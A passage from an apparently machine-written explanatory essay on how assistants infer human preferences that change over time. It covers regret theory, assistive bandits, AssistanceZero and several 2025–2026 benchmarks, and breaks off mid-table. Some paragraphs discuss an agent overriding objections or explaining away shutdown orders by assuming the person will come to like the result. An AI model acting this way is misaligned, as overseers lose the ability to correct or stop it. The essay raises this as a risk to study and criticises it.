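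Each response in the benchmark's codes also depends only on the principal's latest action, so the benchmark does not use the fact that someone who wanted coffee yesterday probably wants it today. The two-step update was based entirely on that fact. The game also has no off switch and no option to ask before acting, so an agent could achieve low regret without being corrigible or deferential.

### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

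Even learning the best fixed code is too hard in general. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore give algorithms that have low regret against a lower benchmark, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed code would earn. If that code would earn 0.9 a round, the pair is guaranteed to eventually average at least about 0.57.

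The fraction comes from a property called submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. A code is a list of signals, each with a response, and the principal uses whichever entry best suits the current preference. Adding an entry helps less when the list already has good entries for most preferences. Algorithms that use this property can find a list at least 63% as good as the best one in a reasonable time.

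No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve many problems that most computer scientists think are intractable. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together contain as many items as possible. In a game where the principal's actions are pure signals, each response satisfies some set of preferences and k signals allow k different responses, so finding the best code is equivalent to solving maximum coverage.

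This is a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible game. The perfect code is easy to find in a game with only two drinks and two tins.

### A stable principal and an adaptive agent

The principal and the agent also have to arrive at the same code without discussing it. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the principal runs an algorithm that repeatedly chooses a complete code for both players, based on all the preferences so far. The principal then plays their own half, while the agent, which never sees the code, has to learn its half from the rewards.

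Every time the principal changes the code, the agent has to learn again, so its performance depends on its *tracking regret*, which is how much less it earns than the best sequence of responses with a limited number of changes. Suppose one response is right for the first 50 rounds and another for the next 50. An agent that sticks with the first response earns 50, which is as much as any single response could earn. But a sequence with one change would have earned 100, so the agent's tracking regret is 50.

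Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's total regret is at most the sum of two main parts (plus a small allowance for bad luck):

- the regret the principal's algorithm would have if it controlled both players;
- the agent's tracking regret, measured against as many changes as the principal's algorithm makes.

So the principal should be stable, rarely changing its code, and the agent should be adaptive. Here the agent tracks the principal's *code*, so the preferences can change every day without causing the agent trouble if the code stays the same.

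For the agent's side, they suggest running a separate learner for each of the principal's actions. A standard choice is the Fixed-Share algorithm, which after every round moves a little weight from the responses that have done well to all the others. Like the 2% chance of change in the two-step update, this keeps any response from falling so far behind that it can't recover quickly.

The speed of learning depends on how often the principal's algorithm changes its code. It does so roughly √T times in T rounds, and the agent's tracking regret over p changes grows like √(Tp). With p = √T, the regret grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The average regret per round then falls like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

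If the principal and agent can prepare in advance, total regret grows like √T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. To prepare, the pair agree on a secret random string of actions and a way to spell out codes. When the principal wants to change the code, they act out the string to alert the agent, then spell out the agent's new instructions. With two possible actions and 10,000 rounds, the string is 27 actions long and the instructions take two more. During those 29 mornings, what the principal reaches for doesn't depend on what they want to drink. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair could reach the √T rate without this preparation.

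The guarantees are also slow to take effect. If each learner has two actions and the unstated constants in the bounds are set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until more than 200 million rounds have passed, and the √T bound guarantees nothing until about two million. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, so an actual agent might learn much faster. But real principals are unlikely to follow the algorithm that the proof assigns to them. The theorems establish that two well-designed learners can cope with any preset pattern of changing preferences, but not how well one of them would do with an ordinary person.

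### When preferences react to past play

Everything in these guarantees depends on nature writing down the preferences before the game begins. If nature can instead choose each preference after seeing how the previous rounds went, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are games in which the regret per round never falls below

(M − 1)/(2M + 2),

where M is the number of actions the principal can use as signals, and there are more preferences than signals. For M = 2 this is 1/6. It rises towards 1/2 as M grows.

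The proof for M = 2 needs only three drinks, two signals, and a reward of 1 whenever the agent makes the drink the principal wants.

1. Looking back over all T rounds, at least one of the drinks was the wanted one in no more than a third of them. A code that gives up on that drink and uses the two signals for the other two is right at least two thirds of the time.
2. During the game, the principal and agent may choose their actions at random, but they do so independently of each other. After any given signal, the agent can make at most one drink with probability above one half. Two signals can therefore lead reliably to at most two drinks.
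3. This leaves at least one drink that the principal will get with probability one half at most, whichever signal they use. Nature knows the history and both players' methods, so it can make this the drink that the principal wants.
4. The pair is then right at most half the time on average, while the best fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The difference is 1/6.

The same steps with M signals and M + 1 drinks give M/(M + 1) − 1/2, which equals the formula above.

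The independence in the second step is essential. If the principal and agent shared a random number that nature couldn't see, they could use it to pick which drink to give up on each morning, and they would be right two thirds of the time whatever nature chose.

This bound is for regret against the full benchmark, while the positive results are for regret against 63% of it. With two signals, the benchmark is two thirds a round, and 63% of that is about 0.42. A pair that is right half the time does better than that, so the bound for M = 2 doesn't rule out a 63% guarantee for preferences that react to past play. The same calculation with four or more signals does rule it out, though with four the shortfall is less than 0.01 a round.

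The bound is a worst case and not a model of people. A principal who behaved like nature in this proof would have to know the agent's probabilities every morning and always come to prefer the drink it was least likely to make. They would also need to have more preferences than ways of expressing them, which is less likely for a person who can name the drink they want.

The assumption that preferences change on their own matters mainly because it excludes from the positive results every case in which the agent's behaviour affects what the principal comes to want. The results cover a principal who would have gone off coffee in June anyway, but not one who went off it because the agent had made it every day since March. The second case is excluded even though it involves nothing adversarial.

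## Telling a changed preference from a mistake or a discovery

An agent that allows for drift treats a run of surprising choices as a sign that its principal now wants something else. But a principal who has always chosen coffee may start choosing tea for at least four reasons:

- A *slip*: they still want coffee and know it, but they picked up the wrong tin.
- A *new situation*: their taste always depended on the circumstances, and the circumstances are different. They like tea in hot weather, and it is hot.
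- A *discovery*: coffee never agreed with them, and they have just found out that it causes their headaches.
- A *changed preference*: coffee suited them in March and no longer does.

In the language of the assistance game, a new situation changes the state of the world, a discovery changes the person's own estimate of θ, and only a changed preference changes θ itself. A slip changes none of these. The right response differs too:

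| Cause | What to make tomorrow | What the earlier coffees mean |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Coffee | Still good evidence |
| New situation | Tea until the weather cools | Good evidence about cool mornings |
| Discovery | Tea | Poor evidence, because the person was mistaken at the time |
| Changed preference | Tea | Right at the time, but little guide to today |

To order tomorrow's drink, the agent only needs to know whether the person's choice was a slip. Other decisions also depend on why the person stopped choosing coffee. Cancelling a coffee subscription makes sense after a discovery or a lasting change of taste, but not when the person is only avoiding coffee during a heatwave. The agent should also stop ordering cola if the person has discovered that caffeine gives them headaches, but not if they are just bored with coffee.

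### Six mornings that fit all four

Suppose the principal chooses coffee on three mornings and then tea on three. As before, they reach for the drink they currently think best 80% of the time. Before the fourth morning, the agent gives a 2% probability to each of the three real causes having just arisen, and 94% to nothing having happened, in which case any tea is a slip. Bayes' rule then gives:

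| Teas in a row | Slips | New situation | Discovery | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 49% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

(The rows don't all add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Each repeated choice of tea makes a slip less likely, but the other three explanations remain equally likely even after a hundred teas, because each predicts tea 80% of the time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personal assistants based on real users' histories, treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated patterns as a possible shift in what the user wants. This rule is sensible for spotting slips, but it can't show which kind of shift has happened.

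For that, the agent needs evidence from outside the sequence, such as what else was happening at the time. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of assistants that talk to the same user over a long period, ties every change in its simulated users' preferences to a recorded life event, and the event can imply the new preference before the user mentions it. An agent that knew about a doctor's appointment on the third afternoon could reasonably favour discovery as the explanation.

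The agent can also learn by changing the choice it offers. Someone avoiding caffeine might accept decaf, while someone tired of the taste of coffee would not. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an agent that learns this way. In one of their examples, a person walks through a maze towards a target that the agent doesn't know, and the agent decides which doors to unlock. Each new layout gives the person different routes to choose from, and their choice rules out more possible targets. They show that the agent can learn the reward function efficiently if its actions affect the person's environment enough. However, they assume that the person knows the reward function and that it never changes, so their proof doesn't cover discoveries or changed preferences.

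### Helping someone who is still finding out

Discovery gets a model of its own in the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between several options, traditionally the arms of slot machines, whose average payoffs the player can learn only by trying them. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
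2. The robot sees the request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the robot chose and experiences the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The payoffs are fixed, so the person's requests change only because of chance and what they learn. The aim is to keep regret low, with regret measured here against choosing the best option every time.

A robot can easily help someone who already knows what they want by choosing whatever the person has asked for most often. If there are two drinks, the person asks for the right one 80% of the time, and each wrong drink served adds 1 to the regret, Chan and colleagues' bound limits the expected regret to 5, however many drinks the robot serves. By contrast, even the best learner's regret in a nontrivial bandit problem keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

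The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose tea is always worth 0.6, and coffee is worth 1 on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest. The person knows the value of tea but not of coffee. They try coffee first and afterwards ask for whichever drink has the better average so far. With probability 20%, the first cup is worth 0 and they ask for tea. Even if the robot makes one more coffee before it follows the new requests, the average for coffee is at most 0.5, so the person keeps asking for tea. The robot soon makes tea every day, and the pair loses an average of 0.2 a morning for good. (The numbers are an illustration, but Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen.)

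A different robot can help this person. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret can shrink to zero as long as the person asks for the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise chooses what the person has asked for most. The occasional trials give the person enough experience to correct a false first impression. But to help the person discover what they like, the robot must sometimes disobey them, for example by making coffee when they have just asked for tea. In this model, the person can't refuse the coffee.

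### Are better learners easier to help?

Someone who chooses poorly alone can sometimes do as well as the best possible learner with a robot's help. Suppose every result is either good or bad, and a person sticks with an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, they keep abandoning the best option after a single bad result. But a robot can infer each result from whether they ask for the same option again, and then follow the best strategy itself.

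More generally, the person's requests have to contain enough information about which option is best. With four options, even a perfectly skilled robot can keep its error rate at or below 10% only if the requests so far contain at least 0.8 bits of that information.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. They trained robots to help particular kinds of learner, and measured how much total reward each robot added or lost compared with the person acting alone:

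| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks after good results, switches after bad ones | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
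| Near-optimal learner (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

People who switched after every bad result had a regret of 3.5 when helped by a robot with an accurate model of how they chose, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across the strategies tested, people whose early choices carried more information about the best option had lower regret with help (r = −0.82). The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help because the robot's training was imperfect, since a robot could always do exactly what the person asked.

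The results in the right-hand column are more worrying. Assuming that a learner already knew what they wanted made four of the five kinds of people worse off than having no robot. In a separate test, the same assumption left the agent with a worse estimate of the rewards after only five choices than it had started with for three of the five kinds.

All of these learners were computer programs. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied people. It found that an agent slightly better than its human partner could greatly improve the partner's performance, while an equally good one could make it much worse. An agent's suggestions also affect how people explore, which the theorems about fixed learning strategies don't cover.

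### What an observer can recover

An agent that only watches can, in one respect, learn more from a person who is still learning than from an expert. An expert who always picks coffee shows that coffee is best, but not whether tea is nearly as good or undrinkable. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out that a learner also shows when they give up on an option, which is evidence of how bad it was.

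They prove that the accuracy of any such estimate depends on how often the learner tries the option. If the learner tries it n times on average, no method can in general guarantee an error below 1/(16√n), so halving this limit takes four times as many tries. A good learner soon stops trying bad options, so the observer gets little data about them. Some learners also reveal almost nothing about how much better one option is than another. For example, if someone tries drinks at random for a month and then settles on the best, their choices show which drink they prefer but not by how much, because the length of the trial doesn't depend on how the drinks tasted.

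*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from single choices to tasks in which actions also affect what happens next. The true reward function is again fixed, but unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, the observer can't intervene. The paper compares two assumptions about the learner.

The weaker assumption is that the learner's average regret per round eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify good choices by assuming that the learner's latest choice was best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But the observer can't in general recover how much the learner values the other options. Someone who has chosen coffee every day might dislike tea or might be equally happy with it, and watching them choose coffee again won't show which.

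The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by the Boltzmann model, using an estimate of the rewards that gets closer to the truth. Every option then keeps some chance of being chosen, and the observer can work backwards from the frequencies. For two drinks, the estimated difference in value is

(1/β) · ln(number of coffees / number of teas).

With β = ln 4, an 80:20 split gives a difference of 1, the correct value in the running example. Suppose the person chose at random on the first 50 mornings because they didn't yet know what they liked. Those mornings bias the estimate, but less so as more mornings are observed. After 100 mornings the expected split is 65:35, which gives a difference of 0.45, and after 500 it is 385:115, which gives 0.87.

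Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's average error over T rounds falls at a rate of 1/√T, the observer's does too, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every option, and it is weak when some option is very rare. They leave open whether sharper guarantees hold for predicting this learner's best choice and pattern of choices.

This approach treats the person's choices on the first 50 mornings as part of finding out what they want, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would assume they already knew. But both approaches assume a single reward function, and the frequency method would average coffee and tea together if the person's taste really changed.

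Choices alone can't show whether a person's preference has changed or she has corrected a mistake about what suits her. Suppose tea has always suited Ann better, but until June she believed that coffee did. Coffee suited Bea better until June, tea has suited her better since, and she knew this all along. If each chooses by the Boltzmann model according to her current beliefs, their choice probabilities are identical every morning. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore aim to recover only the learner's beliefs, which they say are all that choices reveal about rewards without further information. Even estimates of these beliefs become unreliable once the learner has nearly settled on one option, because a strong belief and a very strong one then produce almost the same behaviour.

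An agent that could see outcomes as well as choices would have a better chance of telling a changed preference from a mistake or a discovery. If Ann's headaches were as frequent in March as in May, she probably made a discovery.

### Is every change really a discovery?

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a separate category for changed preferences. On this view, Bea also has a deeper, fixed preference, such as for a drink that wakes her up without making her feel ill, and she is always learning which drinks satisfy it. The standard assistance game would then not need to change. Its θ would stand for the deeper preference, and the agent would only have to account for the fact that the person doesn't fully know it either.

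Every sequence of choices fits some fixed reward function. For example, one function can rank coffee highest for the first thousand cups and tea highest afterwards. No sequence can therefore refute the view that a person has a single fixed reward function. But the view then explains nothing, and the agent would still have to learn when the next switch is coming.

The view becomes testable if "learning" means responding to new information. People's preferences should then change when they get new information and stay the same otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of psychology and economics research relevant to this prediction, to support its view that people construct preferences through experience.

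Some evidence fits the idea of a deeper preference. People often keep the same goal while changing how they pursue it, and their most abstract values are relatively persistent. People tend to like an option more after choosing it, but mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, and learning seems to be part of the reason. When hunger changes what people want, it looks more like a change in their situation than a change in their preferences.

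Other findings are harder to explain as learning. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller, earlier one as it gets close, even though they have learned nothing new about either. People also favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. These choices are hard to explain as mistakes under the Boltzmann model, because it treats mistakes as random and these shift predictably in one direction. Calling one of the two choices a mistake would also require knowing which one, and the behaviour alone doesn't show that.

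I therefore think it is too strong to say that all apparent change in preferences is learning, although a lot of it probably is. An agent that assumed this would keep looking for mistakes in choices that were right when the person made them. It should still consider discovery as an explanation, because otherwise it would misread people who are trying things out.

### If there is no fixed preference to learn

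Some participants in online discussions of corrigibility go further and doubt that people have any fixed values, even ones they would reach after long reflection. If people's values always remain open to revision, an agent would be wrong to learn them once and treat them as final.

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes human values as underdefined, contradictory and open to manipulation. If an agent knew that a billionaire's true reward function was R, being corrigible would seem to mean respecting R and not steering him away from it. If he has no such R, it is much less clear what counts as steering. Armstrong suggests that clear cases of incorrigible behaviour, such as threats and tricks, are easier to identify than corrigible behaviour. Replying to the post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely.

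The two views have different consequences for deference. If the person is discovering a fixed preference, the agent should defer more as the person learns and, as in the argument from fully updated deference, less as the agent itself learns. In the earlier example, acting was worth 2 on average and deferring was worth 6 − 10e, where e is the probability that the person errs. A person with no relevant experience might be right only half the time, which makes deferring worth 1, so the agent should act without asking. Once experience has reduced the error rate to 10%, deferring is worth 5, so the agent should defer.

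Chan and colleagues' robots behaved much like this in a variant where the robot could either choose for the person or let them choose. The robots first chose options for the person to experience, then watched the person choose, and finally went back to choosing for the person, using their best estimate.

That is harmless with drinks, but an agent could use the same reasoning to override almost any objection, by claiming that the person hasn't yet found out that they will like the result. The agent may sometimes be right, but if it is wrong, each further objection will look to it like the same ignorance, much as Carey's faulty agent could explain away any number of shutdown orders.

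The off-switch argument gives the value of deferring as E[max(U, 0)], which assumes that the action already has some value U to the principal and that their answer reveals it. If the principal forms a preference only when the agent asks, there is no U beforehand for the answer to reveal. So a lack of fixed values isn't enough for the off-switch argument, though it seems to favour lasting deference because the agent always has something left to learn.

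If an action is good partly because the person chose it, the agent could still have reason to ask, since an accurate prediction of their answer would not be a substitute. But the designers would have to build the value of the person's choice into the reward function and decide whose evaluation has authority when a person's answers conflict. They would also have to address the agent's ability to get either answer by choosing how to phrase the question.

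## How well tested assistants keep up with changing preferences

Most of the results so far are about idealised agents in very small games. Since 2025, researchers have also tested working assistants, including one trained by solving an assistance game and several built on large language models. Different tests measure whether an assistant remembers a change its user has stated, infers one the user hasn't stated, or accepts a correction after getting something wrong. An assistant that does one of these well won't necessarily do the others well.

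### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier methods for solving assistance games handled fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point when an action brings the site one step closer to the plan and lose a point when an action takes it one step further away.

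The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, it couldn't predict the plan and put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it mainly learned that building loses points.

AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, learns to predict the plan separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows what each move leads to. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan. The network therefore learns to predict both from the history of the game, and the search uses these predictions as follows:

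1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and scores the two actions by their average reward over the plans that the network considers possible.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, where it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
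5. It uses the total to revise its estimate of how good the first action was.

The assistant's prediction of the plan serves as its belief about θ. No network could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, so this one gives ten probabilities for each location. These are enough to score actions because the reward depends on each location separately. If the assistant is 70% sure that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is only 40% sure, the same action is worth −0.2, so it does better to watch the person for longer.

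Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by the assistant |
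|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Imitating an expert corresponds to the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their responses. The experiment did not include full RLHF, in which people usually compare single responses, because it is hard to say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The results therefore show that the assistance game did better than imitation, but not that it would do better than RLHF.

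How well the assistants did also depended on which simulated person they were trained with. Two of the eight human models tested were trained purely to maximize reward, and one of those approximated the noisily rational model that much of the theory relies on. Both built houses much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best results came from models that combined imitation of recorded human play with some planning.

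Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

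However, the plan could not change within an episode, so the study measured how well the assistant inferred a fixed goal. The game draws the plan once at the start, as in the original definition of an assistance game, and each participant rebuilt the same house every time. The assistant might adapt to someone who decides halfway through that they want a lower roof, because that person would also start by breaking blocks. But it trained only with simulated people who kept to one plan, and nobody tested it with a person who changed theirs.

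### Asking before acting and accepting corrections afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) did test changes in users' preferences. Its agent is a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) that keeps short notes about each user. When a request comes in, the agent looks up the relevant notes. If the notes don't make clear what the user wants, it can ask one question before acting, and it saves the answer. If it then does the wrong thing, the user tells it so, and it adds a note or rewrites an old one.

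They tested it on two kinds of task. In a simulated home and office, it fetched or put away objects for 40 users. In a simulated shop, it chose one of three products for each of 20 users, or bought nothing if none was acceptable. Other language models played the users from written profiles, although each purchase in the shop was judged by fixed rules.

The agent first learned each user's preferences with feedback, then took a test without any. Next, the experimenters changed the profiles without telling the agent. In the household tasks they reversed the reasoning behind each preference, so that a user who took herbal tea when drowsy, in order to rest, now wanted an energy drink to stay awake. In the shop they reshuffled which product features each user liked. The agent went through a second round of learning and a second test. These are the error rates in the two tests:

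| Agent | Household, old preferences | Household, new preferences | Shop, old preferences | Shop, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 67.7% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Asks before acting, ignores corrections | 45.9% | 64.3% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Accepts corrections, never asks | 32.1% | 31.7% | 61.1% | 33.1% |
| Does both | 29.5% | 31.2% | 58.7% | 29.7% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory at all. Once it had a note that a user's favourite drink was herbal tea, a request for that user's favourite drink no longer seemed ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept serving herbal tea. This is a small practical version of the problem of fully updated deference.

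The shop results fit this account less well, because the agent that only asked questions made far fewer errors after the change than before it, though still more than the agents that accepted corrections. The tests before and after the change also weren't equally hard. The agent with no memory had learned nothing, yet its household error rate fell by 12.5 percentage points, so the new household preferences must have been easier to guess. Comparing agents on the same test is therefore safer than comparing one agent before and after the change.

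Both tests came after a round of learning, so the table doesn't show how many mistakes the agents made immediately after the change. Liang and colleagues also tracked errors during learning, and the agent with both kinds of feedback had the lowest running average. Asking first prevented many early mistakes, but after the second round the household error rate was almost the same with questions (31.2%) as without (31.7%).

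### One mistake for each change

They also prove that if an agent never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to time, even if preferences change only once. If it instead updates after its first mistake following each change, it makes at most one mistake per change.

The proof of the first half can be restated using coffee and tea. Suppose a person switches from coffee to tea once during a span of 100 mornings, and is equally likely to switch on any of them. The agent gets the same request every morning, never asks a question and ignores complaints.

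1. Nothing the agent uses depends on when the switch happens, so its choice of drinks can't depend on it either.
2. On morning 10, there is a 10% chance that the person has already switched. Coffee is therefore wrong with probability 10% and tea with probability 90%. On morning 90, these figures are reversed.
3. The agent does best by making coffee for the first half of the period and tea for the second. On morning *t*, it is then wrong with probability min(*t*, 100 − *t*)/100.
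4. Adding these up gives an average of 25 mistakes. Over T mornings, the total is about T/4.

An agent that accepted the first complaint would make one mistake, whether there were 100 mornings or 10,000.

The proposition assumes that no request seems ambiguous to the agent, so it never asks. But by morning 50, an agent that knew how the switch was chosen would consider coffee and tea almost equally likely, and would have good reason to ask. The assumption fits an agent that trusts its notes indefinitely, but an agent that allows for drift could ask and discover a change before making the wrong drink.

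The second half assumes that every correction is truthful and identifies the right action. If the person mistakenly complains about a correct drink, an agent that rewrites its note after every complaint will make the wrong drink next time and need correcting again. Each false complaint therefore causes one extra mistake, which matters little if the mistakes are about drinks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no proper way of handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

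A companion result shows that if an agent never asks questions, its mistakes on ambiguous requests grow in proportion to the number of such requests. If it asks *k* questions about a request, each with *m* possible answers and each dividing the remaining possibilities well, its chance of error falls to at most 1/*mᵏ*. With 200 ambiguous requests, one good yes-or-no question per request leaves at most 100 mistakes on average, and two such questions leave at most 50. Each change in preferences adds at most one more mistake.

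The experiments measured how well an agent accepts corrections and remembers them. At least in the printed household examples, they didn't test whether it could notice an unstated change. The simulated user says outright that they used to prefer herbal tea and now prefer coffee, so the agent only has to believe them.

### When a confident belief is out of date

People often don't say when their preferences change. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which users mostly reveal changes through what they do. It contains 2,939 multi-session conversations with 250 simulated users in five languages.

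A language model plans each user's changes before the conversation starts. The plan records the old and new preference, the session after which the change takes effect, how large the change is and how openly the user will show it. Another language model then plays the user, with instructions to give concrete details instead of explanations. For example, a user who has started reading in the mornings might mention finishing most of a book before six, without saying that this is unusual. At least three later sessions must involve the area of life that changed, so that the change affects what the assistant should say. About a tenth of users serve as a control and don't change.

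At each turn, the assistant's evidence about a preference is in one of three states. It is *established* if the user has stated the preference and it still holds, and *uncertain* if there have only been hints. It is *revised* if the user clearly stated a preference that has since changed and hasn't yet stated the new one, which leaves the assistant with a confident belief that is out of date.

To find out how an assistant should respond in each state, Dey and colleagues asked people to choose between possible replies. Simply acting on the preference made up 90.4% of choices when the preference was established, but only 6.2% when it was revised. The remaining choices in the revised state were split fairly evenly between asking an open question, checking whether the old preference still held, offering several options and openly dropping the old preference. The test counts all four as acceptable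 in the revised state, and the first three in the uncertain state.

They then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. In one version the model chose among four replies, two of which were acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. In the other it wrote its own reply. The averages were:

| State of the evidence | Acceptable when choosing a reply | Acceptable when writing a reply | Written replies that mainly acted on the remembered preference |
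|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 59% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 52% |

The models could usually recognise a good reply to someone whose preference had changed, but about half the time they didn't write one. GPT-5.4 did best, with 68% of its replies acceptable after the preference changed. When the models failed, they usually kept acting on the old preference.

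When told which kind of reply to give, the models gave it on 95% of turns, so the problem wasn't an inability to write a question or drop an old assumption. Giving them the user's preference history in an organised form had almost no effect. Showing them examples of good replies raised scores by 4.7 points when preferences were revised but lowered scores by 3.4 points when preferences were established. The examples seem to have made the models more cautious in general rather than better at judging when to be cautious.

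In four models whose internal activity could be inspected, a simple classifier identified the state of the evidence from that activity with 80.5% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. But strengthening or removing this signal barely changed what the models did. Rewarding the models during training for connecting the signal to their behavior helped more, raising the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 65.5%. The best ordinary training method tested reached 55.5%.

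These scores measure whether a model stops relying on an outdated belief, which is easier than working out the new preference. An assistant that asked a question on every turn would score 100% in both the uncertain and revised states without noticing any change, though it would score zero on established preferences. But it would avoid the mistake of the question-only agent in the household tasks, which stopped asking too soon.

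### Choosing the new preference over the old one

*HorizonBench* comes closer to testing whether models can infer the new preference itself. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). One user likes to discuss ideas through Socratic questioning, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose the reply that suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the five possible replies fits the old preference.

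The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they answered incorrectly, all 25 chose the outdated reply more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly, and the difference was statistically significant for 23 of them.

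The low absolute scores are partly due to how the questions were selected. Each question was included only if five language models answered it incorrectly without seeing the conversation history. A model that ignores the history and relies on common sense is likely to choose the same wrong answers, which may be why some models did worse than chance. The preference for outdated replies is more informative than the low scores, and it persisted when the selection was less strict.

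A model might choose the outdated reply because it forgot earlier messages or because it didn't draw the right conclusion from them. Forgetting is a problem in long conversations. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models became much worse at following preferences as conversations got longer and as users expressed those preferences less directly. But two of the newest models in *HorizonBench* did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Tools that search the history didn't help either, because the passage about the life event doesn't mention the new preference.

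So current models are considerably better at using a stated change than at inferring an unstated one. It is less clear how often they should infer one. To make its simulated users realistic, *HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. An assistant that knew only that a user had been through such an event would usually be right to keep the old preference. If the event suggested a change but didn't settle it, asking might be best, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow it. These points probably don't explain the whole result, since models also favoured outdated replies when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks.

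Older tests reveal less about this kind of mistake. *HorizonBench* compares its design with nine others, including two earlier versions of the PersonaMem tests. None of the nine always includes the old preference among the possible answers. A wrong answer on PersonaMem could therefore come from an outdated belief, from forgetting or from misunderstanding the user, and the overall score doesn't show which.

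### Does any test measure tracking and corrigibility together?

None of these four tests does. They cover the following abilities:

| Test | Do preferences change? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No | Inferring a fixed goal, including from corrections |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, once per user | Accepting a correction and remembering it |
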